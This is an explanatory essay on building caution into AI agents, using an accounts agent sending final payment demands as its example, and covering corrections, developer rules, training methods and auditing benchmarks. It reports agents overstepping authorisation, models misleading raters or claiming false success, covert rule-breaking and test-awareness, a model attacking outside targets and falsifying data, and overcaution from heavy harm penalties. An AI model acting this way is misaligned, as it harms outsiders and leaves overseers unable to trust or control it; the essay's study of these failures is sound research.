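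Trying to recover from a failure can cause new outward actions. If a mail server sends a letter but its confirmation gets lost, the agent may assume sending failed and send the letter again. *UndoBench* (2026) found severe duplication of this kind in tests that relied mainly on two small open models. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes a similar risk when software restores an agent from a checkpoint, because the agent may repeat what it did after that point. Giving each letter a unique code prevents this if the mail service uses the code to recognise repeats.

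Hapuarachchi (2026), in *Exercised, Rarely Recovered*, examined 38 coding agents and agent platforms and found none that offers compensation for outside effects. Of 128 public reports of people using some recovery feature in real work, 19 described a full recovery, 54 a partial one and 45 a failure. People mostly file such reports when something breaks, so these numbers don't show how often recovery fails. Undo features can also cause damage. In one report, a user of the coding tool Aider undid a bad edit and lost their own unsaved changes with it.

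### What a correction or apology can repair

A database's owner can undo a change by restoring a saved copy, but nobody can restore what a customer used to believe. A correction only adds a second message, which the customer reads with the first still in mind. On Waghmare and Sufi's scale, saving a copy beforehand can move a private file edit into a less serious class, but nothing can do that for a disclosure.

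*Undo for Operators* (Brown and Patterson, 2003) describes an email store with the same limit. Its operators could rewind it, repair it and bring it up to date by replaying what users had done, but the software still had to compensate for inconsistencies visible from outside.

Corrections often work only partly, even when people believe them. In a 1994 experiment, the psychologists Hollyn Johnson and Colleen Seifert gave people reports about a warehouse fire. People first read that there were paint and gas cylinders in a closet, and later that the closet had been empty. Many still used the paint and gas to explain the fire. The correction worked better when it came with another explanation for the fire. The accounts agent should therefore write that the customer's payment had gone to the firm's old account, and not just "please ignore our last letter".

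A correction also has to reach everyone who relied on the original. *Always-On Agents* (2026) recommends linking each outside action to the records that justified it. If the firm discovers that its bank feed missed a week of payments, it can find every demand letter that relied on the feed. It still won't know who forwarded those letters, so the correction should ask recipients to send it to anyone they shared the original with.

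Once the recipient has spent money, an apology alone repairs little. Basil Halperin, Benjamin Ho, John List and Ian Muir tested apologies on about 1.5 million Uber riders after late trips, and reported in 2022 that a coupon for a future trip won back more business than an apology did. Repeated apologies could be worse than none. The study measured what riders spent later, not whether they felt fairly treated. Still, it suggests that if a firm's wrongful demand cost a customer £600 in legal advice, the firm should offer to pay the bill.

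Compensating people or reversing an action doesn't always repair the harm. Lecture notes from the University of Washington list two examples of compensation: cancelled orders after the 2010 Flash Crash, when US share prices fell suddenly, and free credit monitoring after a data breach. Cancelling a trade can largely restore what the traders had, because the exchange keeps the records and can change them. Credit monitoring only helps people notice misuse of their data.

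A final demand sent to the wrong address is more like the data breach. If the customer owes the money, the letter contains nothing to correct. The firm can ask the stranger to delete it, and should tell the customer what happened before anyone else does.

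## How can caution be written into rules and trained?

Approval gates, delays and repairs work from outside the model. A developer can also try to make the model itself careful, so that the accounts agent looks for a dispute before it drafts a demand. The developer usually starts by writing a description of how the model should behave, then uses it in training.

### What three developers tell their models

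Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (January 2026) relies mainly on judgement. Anthropic asks Claude to consider how severe and how reversible a harm would be, among other factors. Claude has to meet a higher standard when it acts without instructions than when it follows them, and a higher one for direct harm than for harm caused through someone else's free choice. Anthropic also wants Claude to be honest and considerate towards people who aren't its principals, though Claude doesn't have to represent their interests. For example, an agent negotiating for a buyer shouldn't lie to the seller, but it doesn't have to get the seller a better price.

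OpenAI's Model Spec (2025) ranks instructions in a chain of command. In the October 2025 edition, OpenAI tells its models to identify actions that depend on a guess about what the user wants, and to "ask clarifying questions as appropriate". It also warns about mistakes in carrying out a task, such as sharing damaging falsehoods that social media might amplify about a person, and recommends controlling side effects to limit the damage. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* adds that agents have to fill in details the user left out while controlling what they change in the real world.

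Microsoft's draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct puts human control first. The 37-page draft is meant to guide model development from 2027 (Revell, 2026, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*). It bars models from resisting shutdown or hiding their reasoning (Bishop, 2026, *Microsoft floats rules for its AI models as industry weighs slowdown*). The Chinese business site Huxiu reports that models also may not widen their own goals, and that Microsoft is willing to give up some autonomy and generality in return (2026, *微软开始强调“人类控制权”*). A model should fail a task rather than work around the rules (THE Journal, September 2026, *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control*). As of September 2026, Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training.

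If the accounts agent is unsure about a final demand and the owner is available, all three documents favour asking the owner. Their guidance would probably lead to different decisions if the owner can't be reached on the last day for the separate £2,000 claim. Claude would weigh the lost claim against the harm to the customer, and might look for a milder letter that preserves the claim. A model following OpenAI's rules would try to infer what the owner most likely wanted, and an owner who told it to chase debts presumably wouldn't want to lose one. Under Microsoft's draft, an agent with no clear authority to threaten legal action should let the claim lapse. These are interpretations of very general texts, and a real model could decide otherwise.

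Suppose the owner orders the agent to send a final demand for payment to a customer who has already paid. Under Anthropic's constitution, Claude should not harm or deceive third parties on a principal's behalf, which covers this case directly. OpenAI's ban on illegal acts leads to the same result less directly, since knowingly demanding money that nobody owes may be fraud. A rule about human control doesn't settle the matter, because a human is giving the wrongful order.

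Anthropic and OpenAI also restrict models from contacting outsiders on their own initiative. In its constitution, Anthropic tells Claude to treat reporting misconduct to outside parties without authorisation as basically ruled out for now, because Claude's judgement isn't good enough yet, mistakes would do serious harm, and society has no arrangements for handling such reports. OpenAI's Model Spec bars models from making themselves enforcers of law or morality. If ChatGPT really did email the FBI from a user's account, it broke this rule. Microsoft's ban on agents widening their goals would have much the same effect. An accounts agent that suspects a customer of tax evasion should therefore tell the owner, not the tax office.

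Under this rule, some serious wrongdoing will go unreported when the principal is the wrongdoer. The rule is still a sensible default for a system that has access to only a ledger and an inbox, because an innocent explanation often won't appear in either.

Written rules need some means of enforcement. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* distinguishes the model from its harness, the instructions and guardrails around it. A harness can forbid an agent to submit any expense claim without the user's confirmation, regardless of how the model judges the claim. Training matters for the many situations that the harness's designers didn't anticipate.

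### Turning rules into examples

Suppose a developer wants an agent to check for disputes before it threatens legal action. The developer could:

1. Write a scenario in which the owner asks for help with overdue invoices and the customer has sent an email querying the bill.
2. Have the model produce several next steps, such as sending the demand, asking the owner about the query, or refusing to touch the invoice.
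3. Give another model the written rule and have it rank those steps.
4. Train the agent so that it takes highly ranked steps more often.

This procedure builds on *Constitutional AI* (2022), in which Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic had a model criticise and rewrite its own answers according to written principles. They trained the model on the rewrites, then used another model's preferences between answers as the reward for reinforcement learning. OpenAI's deliberative alignment (2024) also teaches the model the text of the rules, so that it can reason about them before acting.

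In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues used OpenAI's method to train models against covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or withholding facts from the user. Across a range of tests that differed from the training, the rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% for OpenAI's o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini. But the trained models also recognised more often that they were being tested, and the researchers found that this recognition itself reduced covert actions. The improvement may therefore be smaller in real work.

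*AgentAlign* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) trained three families of open models on artificial multi-step tasks, some harmful and some harmless. The models' scores on a test of refusing harmful requests rose by 35.8 to 79.5 percentage points, with little or no loss of helpfulness. This training protects strangers from a malicious principal, but it does less for the customer of a well-meaning owner, because the owner's request doesn't look harmful.

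Anthropic also trains for that kind of case by putting Claude in ambiguous situations and reinforcing the choice to pause instead of assuming. Its constitution likewise favours "raising concerns, seeking clarification, or declining to proceed". Anthropic acknowledges that an agent which stops at every possible question loses most of its usefulness, but its description of the training doesn't mention matching scenarios in which pausing is wrong. A developer who trained only on ambiguous cases could end up with an agent that always pauses. One remedy is to copy each scenario, remove the customer's query, add the owner's approval of that particular letter, and reward the agent for sending it.

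### Setting a price on harm and on questions

A ranking shows that asking is better than sending, but not by how much. Reinforcement learning can use amounts:

reward = benefit − λ × harm − c × questions,

where λ is the price of each harm and c is the price of each question. With the earlier figures for the final demand, the accounts agent should learn over enough practice letters to ask when the chance of losing the customer exceeds 0.5%, without anyone having to calculate that limit. It will learn this only if the practice letters provoke realistic reactions.

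*Training Proactive and Personalized LLM Agents* (Sun, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) used a reward of this kind, without the price on harm. The agents did software and research tasks for simulated users who had left out some details. They earned reward for finishing the task and for respecting the user's preferences about how to communicate, and a small bonus if all their questions were easy to answer. They lost reward for questions that took effort, and more for questions that the user couldn't reasonably answer. The scores, out of 100, were:

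| Task and measure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Software: task success | 38.6 | 56.3 |
| Software: low-effort questions | 43.7 | 75.6 |
| Research: task success | 18.2 | 26.6 |
| Research: low-effort questions | 37.6 | 47.7 |

So agents can learn to ask better questions and finish more work at the same time. The trade-off between asking and usefulness was mild here because the agent needed the missing details to succeed. Asking a question that protects somebody outside the task may not help the agent succeed, so training has to reward it directly.

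In *Structured Uncertainty guided Clarification for LLM Agents* (2025), Suri, Mathur and colleagues studied when an agent should ask a question. Their agent estimates how much an answer would reduce its uncertainty about the details of a tool call, then subtracts a penalty for repetitive questions. Compared with strong alternatives, it handled 7% to 39% more of the ambiguous tasks and asked 1.5 to 2.7 times fewer questions. They also used these estimates to train models, then tested whether the models knew when to call a tool, ask for more information or admit that no tool fits. Accuracy rose from 36.5% to 65.2% for a small model and from 36.7% to 62.9% for a larger one, though both still got more than a third of the decisions wrong.

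Neither paper measured harm to outsiders, and Schoen and colleagues didn't try to reduce questions. We can't simply combine their results to predict how an agent trained on all these goals would treat a stranger.

### A budget for harm

Some developers would rather not put a price on harm, and set a limit instead. The agent then maximises its reward on condition that

E[harm] ≤ d,

where d is the average harm that the developer will accept. A common way to train this is to adjust the price λ as training goes on, much as Overman and Bayati's method adjusts its penalty while the agent is at work.

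*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) applied this to a chatbot. People rated answers separately for helpfulness and harmlessness, so they didn't have to weigh one against the other. After three rounds of training, the share of harmful answers on the researchers' test fell from 53.1% to 2.5%, and human raters also found the final model more helpful than the original. However, the model could only write text and couldn't send it to anyone.

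Suppose an agent has 1,000 letters to send to a firm's customers. Each of 900 letters has a 0.3% chance of losing the customer, and each of the other 100 has a 10% chance. If the agent sends them all without asking, the firm loses 12.7 customers on average. If it first asks the owner about the 100 risky letters, and the owner always knows which ones would lose a customer, the average loss falls to 2.7.

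With a budget of five lost customers and no other price on harm, the agent would ask about 77 of the risky letters and send the other 23 without asking, which uses up the budget exactly. The firm would save £460 on questions but lose another 2.3 customers, worth £9,200. An agent has reason to use up its whole budget unless its reward also counts the harm. With the ordinary price of £4,000 per lost customer, the agent would ask about all 100 letters, and the budget would limit losses if the price was wrong.

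An average can also hide harm concentrated in one group. The agent could treat nearly everyone well and stay within its budget while losing five of the 20 customers who read English poorly. Separate budgets for different groups would prevent this, if the developer had identified the right groups.

### Practice on simulated people

Firms don't want to lose real customers while an agent learns, so the agent has to practise on simulated ones. *CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) shows how this can work for users. A model simulates how the conversation might continue after each possible reply, and training rewards the reply based on the outcome. This favours a question that looks unhelpful at first but saves three rounds of corrections later. The trained models scored 18.5% higher on tasks than the alternatives. In a study with 201 people, satisfaction rose by 17.6% and time spent fell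 by 10.4%.

The people in these simulations want the agent's help, unlike someone who receives an unexpected final demand. Simulated customers also tend to be too polite to stand in for that person, and an agent that practises on forgiving people will learn to expect forgiveness from strangers.

Developers could make angry customers more common in training than they are in reality. If 2% of real customers would leave over a letter, 1,000 practice letters produce only about 20 losses. Raising the rate to 20% produces about 200. Each loss must then count a tenth as much, and each peaceful outcome slightly more, or the agent will overestimate the risk tenfold. The developer still has to get the true rate from the firm's records.

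### How often Claude asks

The best figures on how often an agent asks for clarification in ordinary use come from the Claude Code half of *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*. Anthropic had Claude rate the complexity of the goals in 500,000 interactive sessions. Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. People also interrupted it more often as tasks got harder, but the increase was smaller. According to Cosmic, a software vendor, Claude asked questions in 16.4% of turns on the most complex goals, and people interrupted in 7.1%.

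Anthropic cites this pattern as a sign of what its training has achieved. The study doesn't really test that, which would require comparing a model that had the training with one that didn't. It compares hard tasks with easy ones, and harder tasks may contain more gaps that any model would notice. Plan Mode, which has Claude present its plan before starting, may also have affected the numbers.

The study also couldn't establish whether Claude stopped at the right moments. Anthropic says that it may have asked needless questions as well. The reasons for stopping give some idea of what the questions were about:

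| Why Claude stopped | Share of stops |
|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% |
| To ask for credentials or access | 12% |
| To get approval before an action | 11% |

Only the last group resembles the accounts agent's question about a final demand. An agent could often ask about methods and still send the letter without asking first.

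In 32% of interruptions, people were supplying missing technical context or correcting Claude. Claude probably should have asked a question before some of these, but a user may also interrupt to mention something that neither of them could have known was relevant. Telling these cases apart would require going back to individual sessions and asking users which questions they had wanted. Claude assigned the categories, as in the rest of the study.

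### What the mathematics guarantees

Two lines of theoretical work prove that an agent can avoid disasters by asking for help, under assumptions that matter a good deal.

In *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020), Michael Cohen and Marcus Hutter describe an agent that assigns probabilities to theories about how the world works. It takes the most probable theories until their combined probability passes a threshold β, then chooses the plan that does best under the worst of them. At any step, it can instead hand the decision to a mentor, which is a person or policy known to be safe.

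Suppose the accounts agent has three theories of how likely the customer is to leave: 2% (which the agent gives a probability of 80%), 10% (probability 15%) and 30% (probability 5%). If β is 0.9, the agent considers only the first two. Sending the letter is worth at least £50 under both, so the agent prefers sending it to staying silent. A higher β makes the agent more pessimistic. At 0.97, it also has to consider the third theory, under which sending loses £850, so it won't send the letter on its own judgement.

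Cohen and Hutter prove that a sufficiently pessimistic agent will, with a probability as close to 1 as the designer likes, never cause a kind of event that has never happened before. The designer doesn't need to list such events. The agent eventually performs at least as well as its mentor, and the chance that it asks for help falls to zero. The proof assumes that the true theory is among those the agent considers, and that the agent gives enough weight to theories in which an unprecedented event ruins everything afterwards. It also assumes an ideal agent, since no real computer could keep track of so many theories.

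The theorem's guarantee applies to new kinds of event. Wrongful demands are an old problem, so it gives the customer little protection from them. It would have been more relevant to AI Village, whose agents were doing something fairly new when they thanked strangers on their own initiative. An agent with this guarantee would have asked the team first, but the team might well have said yes.

Benjamin Plaut, Hanlin Zhu and Stuart Russell study a more practical learner in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2025). In each round t, the agent sees a situation x_t and takes an action a_t, which has a chance μ(x_t, a_t) of avoiding catastrophe. The chance of getting through all T rounds is the product

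μ(x₁, a₁) × μ(x₂, a₂) × … × μ(x_T, a_T).

Small risks add up quickly when the chances of surviving each round are multiplied together. An agent with a 99.9% chance of surviving each round has only a 37% chance of surviving 1,000 rounds.

The first result is that, in general, any agent either keeps asking the mentor in a fixed share of rounds forever or is almost certain to cause a catastrophe. The second result applies when the mentor's behaviour follows a pattern simple enough to learn, by standard measures of how complicated a set of rules is. As the number of rounds grows, the agent's chance of avoiding catastrophe then approaches the mentor's, and the share of rounds in which it asks falls towards zero. For instance, if the number of questions grew with the square root of the number of letters, the agent would ask about 10 of the first 100 letters and 100 of the first 10,000.

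This also requires that the mentor's choice in one situation be nearly as safe in similar ones, so that the agent can apply what it has learned. The agent can then act alone in situations close to those the mentor has shown it and ask for help when it is far from all of them. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim, Zhu and Russell, 2025) extends the approach to agents whose actions change the situations they face later, sometimes permanently.

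The accounts agent's main difficulty is judging which cases are similar. Two invoices can look identical in the ledger, with the same sum and date, when one customer disputes the bill and the other just forgot to pay. The agent then can't rely on the owner's answer about one to decide what to do about the other, however many answers it has collected. Better records would help more than a better algorithm, because the agent could tell the two invoices apart if one were marked "disputed".

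Both lines of work use the mentor as the standard for the agent. If the mentor is an ill-informed or indifferent owner, an agent that matches them perfectly will do the same harm they would.

### How training goes wrong

If the developer sets the price of harm too high, the agent becomes too cautious. Suppose the developer prices a lost customer at £40,000 instead of £4,000, to be safe. The limit for asking falls from 0.5% to 0.05%, so the agent asks about routine reminders with a 0.3% risk. When the owner is away, it withholds any final demand with more than about a 1.2% chance of losing the customer, instead of the correct limit of 11%.

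There is good evidence that too high a penalty for harm makes models refuse too much, although it comes from chatbots rather than agents. Dai and colleagues compared their method with fixed penalties and found that a very high or very low penalty improved either harmlessness or helpfulness but worsened the other. Bai and colleagues found that when they trained too long, the model became harsh towards people who made harmful requests, or added stock phrases of reassurance to most of its answers. The arithmetic implies that too high a penalty also makes agents ask too many questions, but it is a conjecture that this happens in real training.

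Graders can create the opposite problem, because they usually judge a message before anyone has reacted to it. *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions* (Zhang, Knox and Choi, 2024) points out that raters who see a single turn tend to prefer a direct answer over a clarifying question. When raters saw where each reply would lead, the model trained on their ratings scored about 5% higher on a standard accuracy measure for ambiguous questions and got slightly better at deciding when to ask for clarification.

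Rating an assistant too early can also reward false promises. In *RLHS* (2025), Liang, Hu and colleagues trained assistants to advise customers, for example about what to buy. Training on immediate ratings taught the assistants to make customers optimistic, which raised satisfaction but led to purchases that served the customers worse. Showing raters a simulated outcome before they rated the advice greatly reduced this problem, even though the outcome was only a model's guess.

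In those experiments, the grader was the person who received the advice. With a final demand for payment, the grader sees a firm, polite letter, while the harm falls on a customer who has no say in the grade. The problem is therefore probably worse, though nobody appears to have tested this. If the company records which customers paid, disputed the bill or left within 60 days, a developer could at least wait for those records and use them to replace some of the graders' first impressions.

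An agent may also learn to word its requests so that people approve them. Training encourages this whenever approval leads to reward, since a request that mentions a customer's complaint will be approved less often than one that leaves it out. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues trained models on human approval, without telling them to mislead anyone, and then had people check the models' work under a time limit. People accepted wrong answers more often than before training, by 24.1 percentage points on questions about long texts and 18.3 points on programming tasks, while the models got no better at the tasks.

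In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) rewarded a model for positive ratings from simulated users. An assistant that booked travel learned to claim success after a booking had failed. In other tests, the model learned to pick out users who were easy to manipulate, even when they made up only 2% of users, and behaved normally with the rest. An auditor who sampled a few ordinary conversations could easily have missed the manipulation.

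Neither experiment involved an agent asking permission to act, so we don't know whether agents will learn to slant such requests. It is plausible that they will, because the way a request is presented greatly affects whether people approve unsafe actions. The safest response is to have the software, rather than the agent, supply the most important facts. It can take the sum, the payment record and any open complaint straight from the firm's systems and show them to the owner next to the draft. In training, the developer can reward the agent according to whether the letter turned out to be justified, with no extra reward for getting approval.

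## How can an auditor tell caution from uselessness?

After training, an auditor has to check whether the agent has become careful or merely inactive. An agent that never sends a final demand would get a perfect score on a test that counts only wrongful demands.

### Five figures to report together

An auditor, whether the developer, the firm that uses the agent or an outside body, should publish at least five figures side by side:

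- unauthorised actions
- harm to third parties, whether or not the principal authorised the action
- tasks completed
- questions asked
- needless questions, whose answers the agent could have worked out from its instructions and records.

Suppose an auditor tests the accounts agent on 100 overdue invoices. The owner's instructions and the records settle 80 of them: the agent should send 70 final demands and hold back ten because the customer has disputed the bill. The other 20 are unclear, and the owner would approve half of them. That makes 80 letters the owner wants and 20 the owner doesn't. Four of the wanted letters would go to customers who have already paid, into an old account that nobody checks. Ten of the unwanted ones would go to customers who don't owe the money. If the owner always answers questions correctly, four simple agents would score as follows:

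| Agent | Unauthorised letters | Customers wrongly chased | Wanted letters sent | Questions | Needless questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never sends | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Asks about every letter | 0 | 4 | 80 | 100 | 80 |
| Sends everything | 20 | 14 | 80 | 0 | 0 |
| Asks only about unclear cases | 0 | 4 | 80 | 20 | 0 |

The agent that never sends anything has the best or joint-best score in every column except wanted letters. The agent that asks about everything also sends no unauthorised letters, but at £20 a question it wastes £1,600 of the owner's time. Harm needs a separate column because even the best agent here wrongly chases four customers with the owner's full approval.

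It is better for an auditor to publish the five figures separately than to combine them into one score. To combine them, the auditor would have to decide how many needless questions are as bad as one wrongful demand, and owners and customers would probably disagree about that.

Some test designers already guard against agents that refuse everything. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how government AI institutes scored agents in tests of fraud and information leaks. An agent failed if it refused a harmless task, but passed if it asked for information it needed to do the task safely, for example when several recipients had the same name. The institutes didn't count needless questions separately, so their scores are a poor measure of over-asking.

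### What AuthorizationBench found

*Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) measures how often agents exceed their instructions. Its benchmark, AuthorizationBench, starts from 44 documented cases in which an agent did so. For each case, the researchers recorded the user's instruction, the results that count as finishing the task, and the actions that go too far. In one task, the user asks an agent to diagnose a programming error and lets it consult a forum, but doesn't authorise it to post there. An agent that posts the user's code and then reports the right fix has completed the task and overstepped.

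By varying the setting, the stakes and the pressure on the agent, the researchers expanded the 44 cases into 286 tasks in ten fields, including finance and healthcare. The software didn't block the unauthorised actions, but every task had an authorised route to completion, and a simulated user answered if the agent asked. Four models attempted every task at two levels of reasoning effort and in three harnesses, which made 6,864 runs:

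| | Stayed within authorisation | Overstepped |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the task | 5,118 (74.6%) | 1,209 (17.6%) |
| Didn't complete it | 431 (6.3%) | 106 (1.5%) |

Agents completed 92.2% of the tasks but overstepped in 19.2% of runs. They completed the task without overstepping only 74.6% of the time.

The rate of overstepping ranged from 10.5% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, in its best combination of effort and harness, to 26.6% for Z.ai's GLM 5.3. Across the 24 combinations, the rate did not correlate with how many tasks agents completed, so there was no sign that agents had to be less useful to stay within their instructions.

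An auditor needs to read an agent's overstepping rate together with its completion rate. With both agents at high effort in the OpenHands harness, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash overstepped in 16.8% of runs and Claude Sonnet 5 in 18.9%. But Gemini completed only 60.8% of its tasks, often because it kept exploring until it ran out of steps. It completed 49.0% without overstepping, compared with 77.3% for Sonnet.

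More reasoning didn't reliably reduce overstepping. The overall rate was 19.3% at low reasoning effort and 19.1% at high effort. With more reasoning, GPT-5.6 Sol's rate fell from 17.0% to 13.9%, but Sonnet 5's rose from 16.2% to 19.6%.

The researchers also compared 87 pairs of tasks that differed mainly in what pushed the agent to overstep. Agents overstepped in 23.5% of runs under ordinary pressure, such as a vague instruction or an approved method that took extra steps, and in 17.6% of runs when someone had planted malicious instructions in the material. A likely reason is that developers train models specifically to resist planted instructions. For the accounts agent, a vague request from the owner may therefore be a bigger risk than a fraudulent email.

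In another 91 pairs, agents overstepped at similar rates whether or not the action did direct harm (17.9% with harm, 20.8% without). Tasks without direct harm accounted for 36.6% of the runs in which agents overstepped, so an auditor who counted only harm would have missed those runs.

Agents that consulted the user before finishing overstepped in 14.0% of runs, compared with 21.6% for the rest. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for the model, harness, effort and field. This association doesn't prove that asking prevents overstepping. Agents may ask more often in tasks where the limits are easier to notice, and they might have respected those limits anyway. The simulated user also had instructions to refuse every unauthorised action, which a tired owner wouldn't always do.

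The timing of the questions makes the result harder to interpret. In 68.4% of the 313 runs where agents both asked and overstepped, they asked only after they had overstepped. If we count only questions that came before any overstepping, agents went on to overstep in about 5% of the runs where they asked. That figure overstates the benefit of asking, because an agent that oversteps immediately has no chance to ask first. Researchers could settle whether asking reduces overstepping by requiring agents to ask in a random half of the runs. They would also have to judge which questions were needless, which Zhang and colleagues didn't do.

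The true rate of overstepping in these runs may be higher than 19.2% because the benchmark detects only the actions on each task's list. Claude Opus 5.5 judged the runs, and a human checker agreed with its verdicts on overstepping in 97 of 100 cases.

### What users complain about

*Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026) examines which failures users report. A model searched 163,487 posts from eight Reddit communities and found 6,623 accounts of agents handling a task in a way the user hadn't expected. The agent took a consequential or hard-to-reverse step without asking in 276 of these accounts, and asked when it should have gone ahead in 81.

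The ratio of more than three to one compares Reddit reports, and may not match how often agents act too freely or ask too much. People choose what to post about, and these communities talk mostly about coding. A needless question usually wastes only a little time, so few people will complain about one. In a follow-up survey of 73 experienced users, needless questions had an average severity of about 1.9 out of 5, one of the lowest ratings. Participants considered acting without permission severe but hard to notice, so many cases probably go unreported. Across all 23 types of failure, the number of Reddit reports had almost no correlation with how many participants had experienced each type, though only 14 to 17 people rated each one.

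These are also complaints from the agents' own users. A customer who receives a wrongful demand is unlikely to post about it in a forum for Claude's users, and may not know that an agent sent it.

Complaints are more useful for deciding what to test. In 679 accounts, the agent had misreported what it did, more than twice the number in which it had acted without permission. An auditor therefore shouldn't rely on an agent's own description of its work.

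### What developers' own tests show

Developers publish many of their test results in system cards, the safety documents they issue with new models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes tests in realistic workplace software, with email, messaging and sales tools. OpenAI made the instructions ambiguous and created chances for mistakes, but every task had a safe route to completion. It ran the tests with and without a confirmation policy, which tells the model when to get the user's approval:

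| Outcome | GPT-5.6 Sol | Sol with policy | GPT-6 Astra | Astra with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised external communication | 12.9% | 8.4% | 1.7% | 1.4% |
| Unauthorised transactions | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| Any misaligned outcome | 18.8% | 8.0% | 3.4% | 3.0% |

The policy greatly reduced the older model's unauthorised payments but had less effect on its messages to outsiders. Astra did much better than Sol even without the policy, but OpenAI didn't report tasks completed or approvals requested alongside these rates. Astra may have better judgement, or it may have requested approval more often and completed fewer tasks.

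In another test, OpenAI gave models extremely difficult hacking challenges and planted an unauthorised shortcut nearby. At maximum effort, Sol attacked the shortcut in 55.4% of runs and Astra never did. Astra solved the assigned problem legitimately in 1.3% of runs, so it hadn't given up on the task.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Astra on simulated hacking challenges that appeared to have internet access. In 60 of 499 runs (12%), Astra attacked targets outside the challenge, for example by inventing people to get malicious code into a public project. When AISI ruled out internet access more explicitly, this fell to two of 500 runs. Astra often tried to ask the user's permission, but it sometimes went ahead after getting only automated replies. An auditor who counted its questions without checking what it did next would have overestimated its caution.

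OpenAI acknowledges that a rate of zero in its own test doesn't show that Astra would respect every limit elsewhere. It expanded its discussion of such limitations six days after publishing the card.

A developer's tests can also stop a release. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Ray (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model showed high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond what people had asked without checking back with them. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, writes that people had expected the model to be much better at handling tasks without human help. Neither article gives failure rates, so outsiders can't tell how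 far the model fell short, but the case shows that a newer model can be less careful than the one before it.

Anthropic similarly reports in its system card for Mythos 5 that the model sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals. Its analysis of the model's internal workings indicates that the model is aware at the time that these actions are transgressive. In a later card, for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low" because of recent incidents during cybersecurity tests. This suggests that its planned measurements had missed something.

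### What zero failures can prove

An auditor who sees no failures can't conclude that the failure rate is zero. If an agent fails with probability p in each of n independent trials, the chance of seeing no failures is

(1 − p)^n.

The usual 95% upper limit on an agent's failure rate p is the rate at which it would have a 5% chance of completing n trials without a failure. For large n, this limit is about 3/n, so no failures in 3,000 trials supports only a rate below about one in 1,000. If 10,000 firms each sent ten final demands a year through such an agent, about 100 wrongful demands a year would still be consistent with the test result.

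Small tests easily miss rare failures. In one task described in OpenAI's system card, Apollo Research found that Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs. At that rate, a test of 100 runs would have an 84% chance of finding no falsified data.

The limit also depends on how many trials gave the agent a chance to fail. If 0.8% of tool calls are irreversible, as in Anthropic's sample, 3,000 ordinary calls will include only about 24 irreversible ones. If the agent doesn't fail on any of those 24, the auditor can conclude only that its failure rate on irreversible actions is below about 12%. Lowering the limit to one in 1,000 would take about 375,000 ordinary calls. Tests built around irreversible actions would need far fewer.

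Repeating the same tasks adds less information than it seems to. Suppose an auditor runs 100 tasks 30 times each, and each task gives the same result every time. The 3,000 runs then amount to only 100 trials, and a record with no failures supports a failure rate below about 3%.

Real agents vary somewhat from run to run. Zhang and colleagues repeated 30 tasks three times with every combination of model, effort and harness. Agents completed the task without overstepping in 75.7% of individual runs, and did so all three times in 63.6% of cases. If the runs had been independent, the second figure would have been about 43%. Some agents are evidently reliable on some tasks and unreliable on others, so an auditor learns more from adding tasks than from adding repeats.

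Treating related runs as independent can also create false findings. The difference between harmful and harmless overstepping looked convincing when Zhang and colleagues treated every run as independent (p = 0.002, where p is the probability of a gap at least this large if there were no real difference), but not when they treated each pair of tasks as one observation (p = 0.12).

These limits assume that the judge detects every failure. If it misses 17%, as Claude Code's classifier did with overeager actions, a clean record in 3,000 trials supports only a failure rate below about one in 830. A judge that wrongly flags 0.4% of good letters will also produce about 12 false alarms in 3,000, which could easily outnumber the real failures. A person therefore has to check each flag before the auditor reports a rate.

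### What test environments miss

In AuthorizationBench, simulated services and scripted characters stand in for the outside world, so nobody hires a lawyer over a letter or shows it to a journalist. Auditors can use such tests to count unauthorised letters fairly accurately, but not to measure how much harm the letters would do to real recipients. The simulated user is also unusually helpful, since it always has a clear goal and answers however many questions the agent asks.

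Zhang and colleagues also limited each run to five minutes and 35 turns, so they couldn't observe an agent that gradually takes on more authority over several weeks, or a customer who gets six reminders because six separate runs each sent one.

An agent may also behave better if it suspects a test. Apollo found that Astra mentioned being evaluated in 50.6% of samples at maximum effort. Partly for this reason, Apollo didn't consider low rates of misbehaviour in its tests substantial evidence about the model's alignment. Anthropic said it withheld full results from a set of extreme scenarios because Claude Haiku 4.5 had shown many clear signs of recognising them as tests (quoted in Willison, 2025). The forum post *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious* raises the same doubt about Astra's clean record with the planted shortcut.

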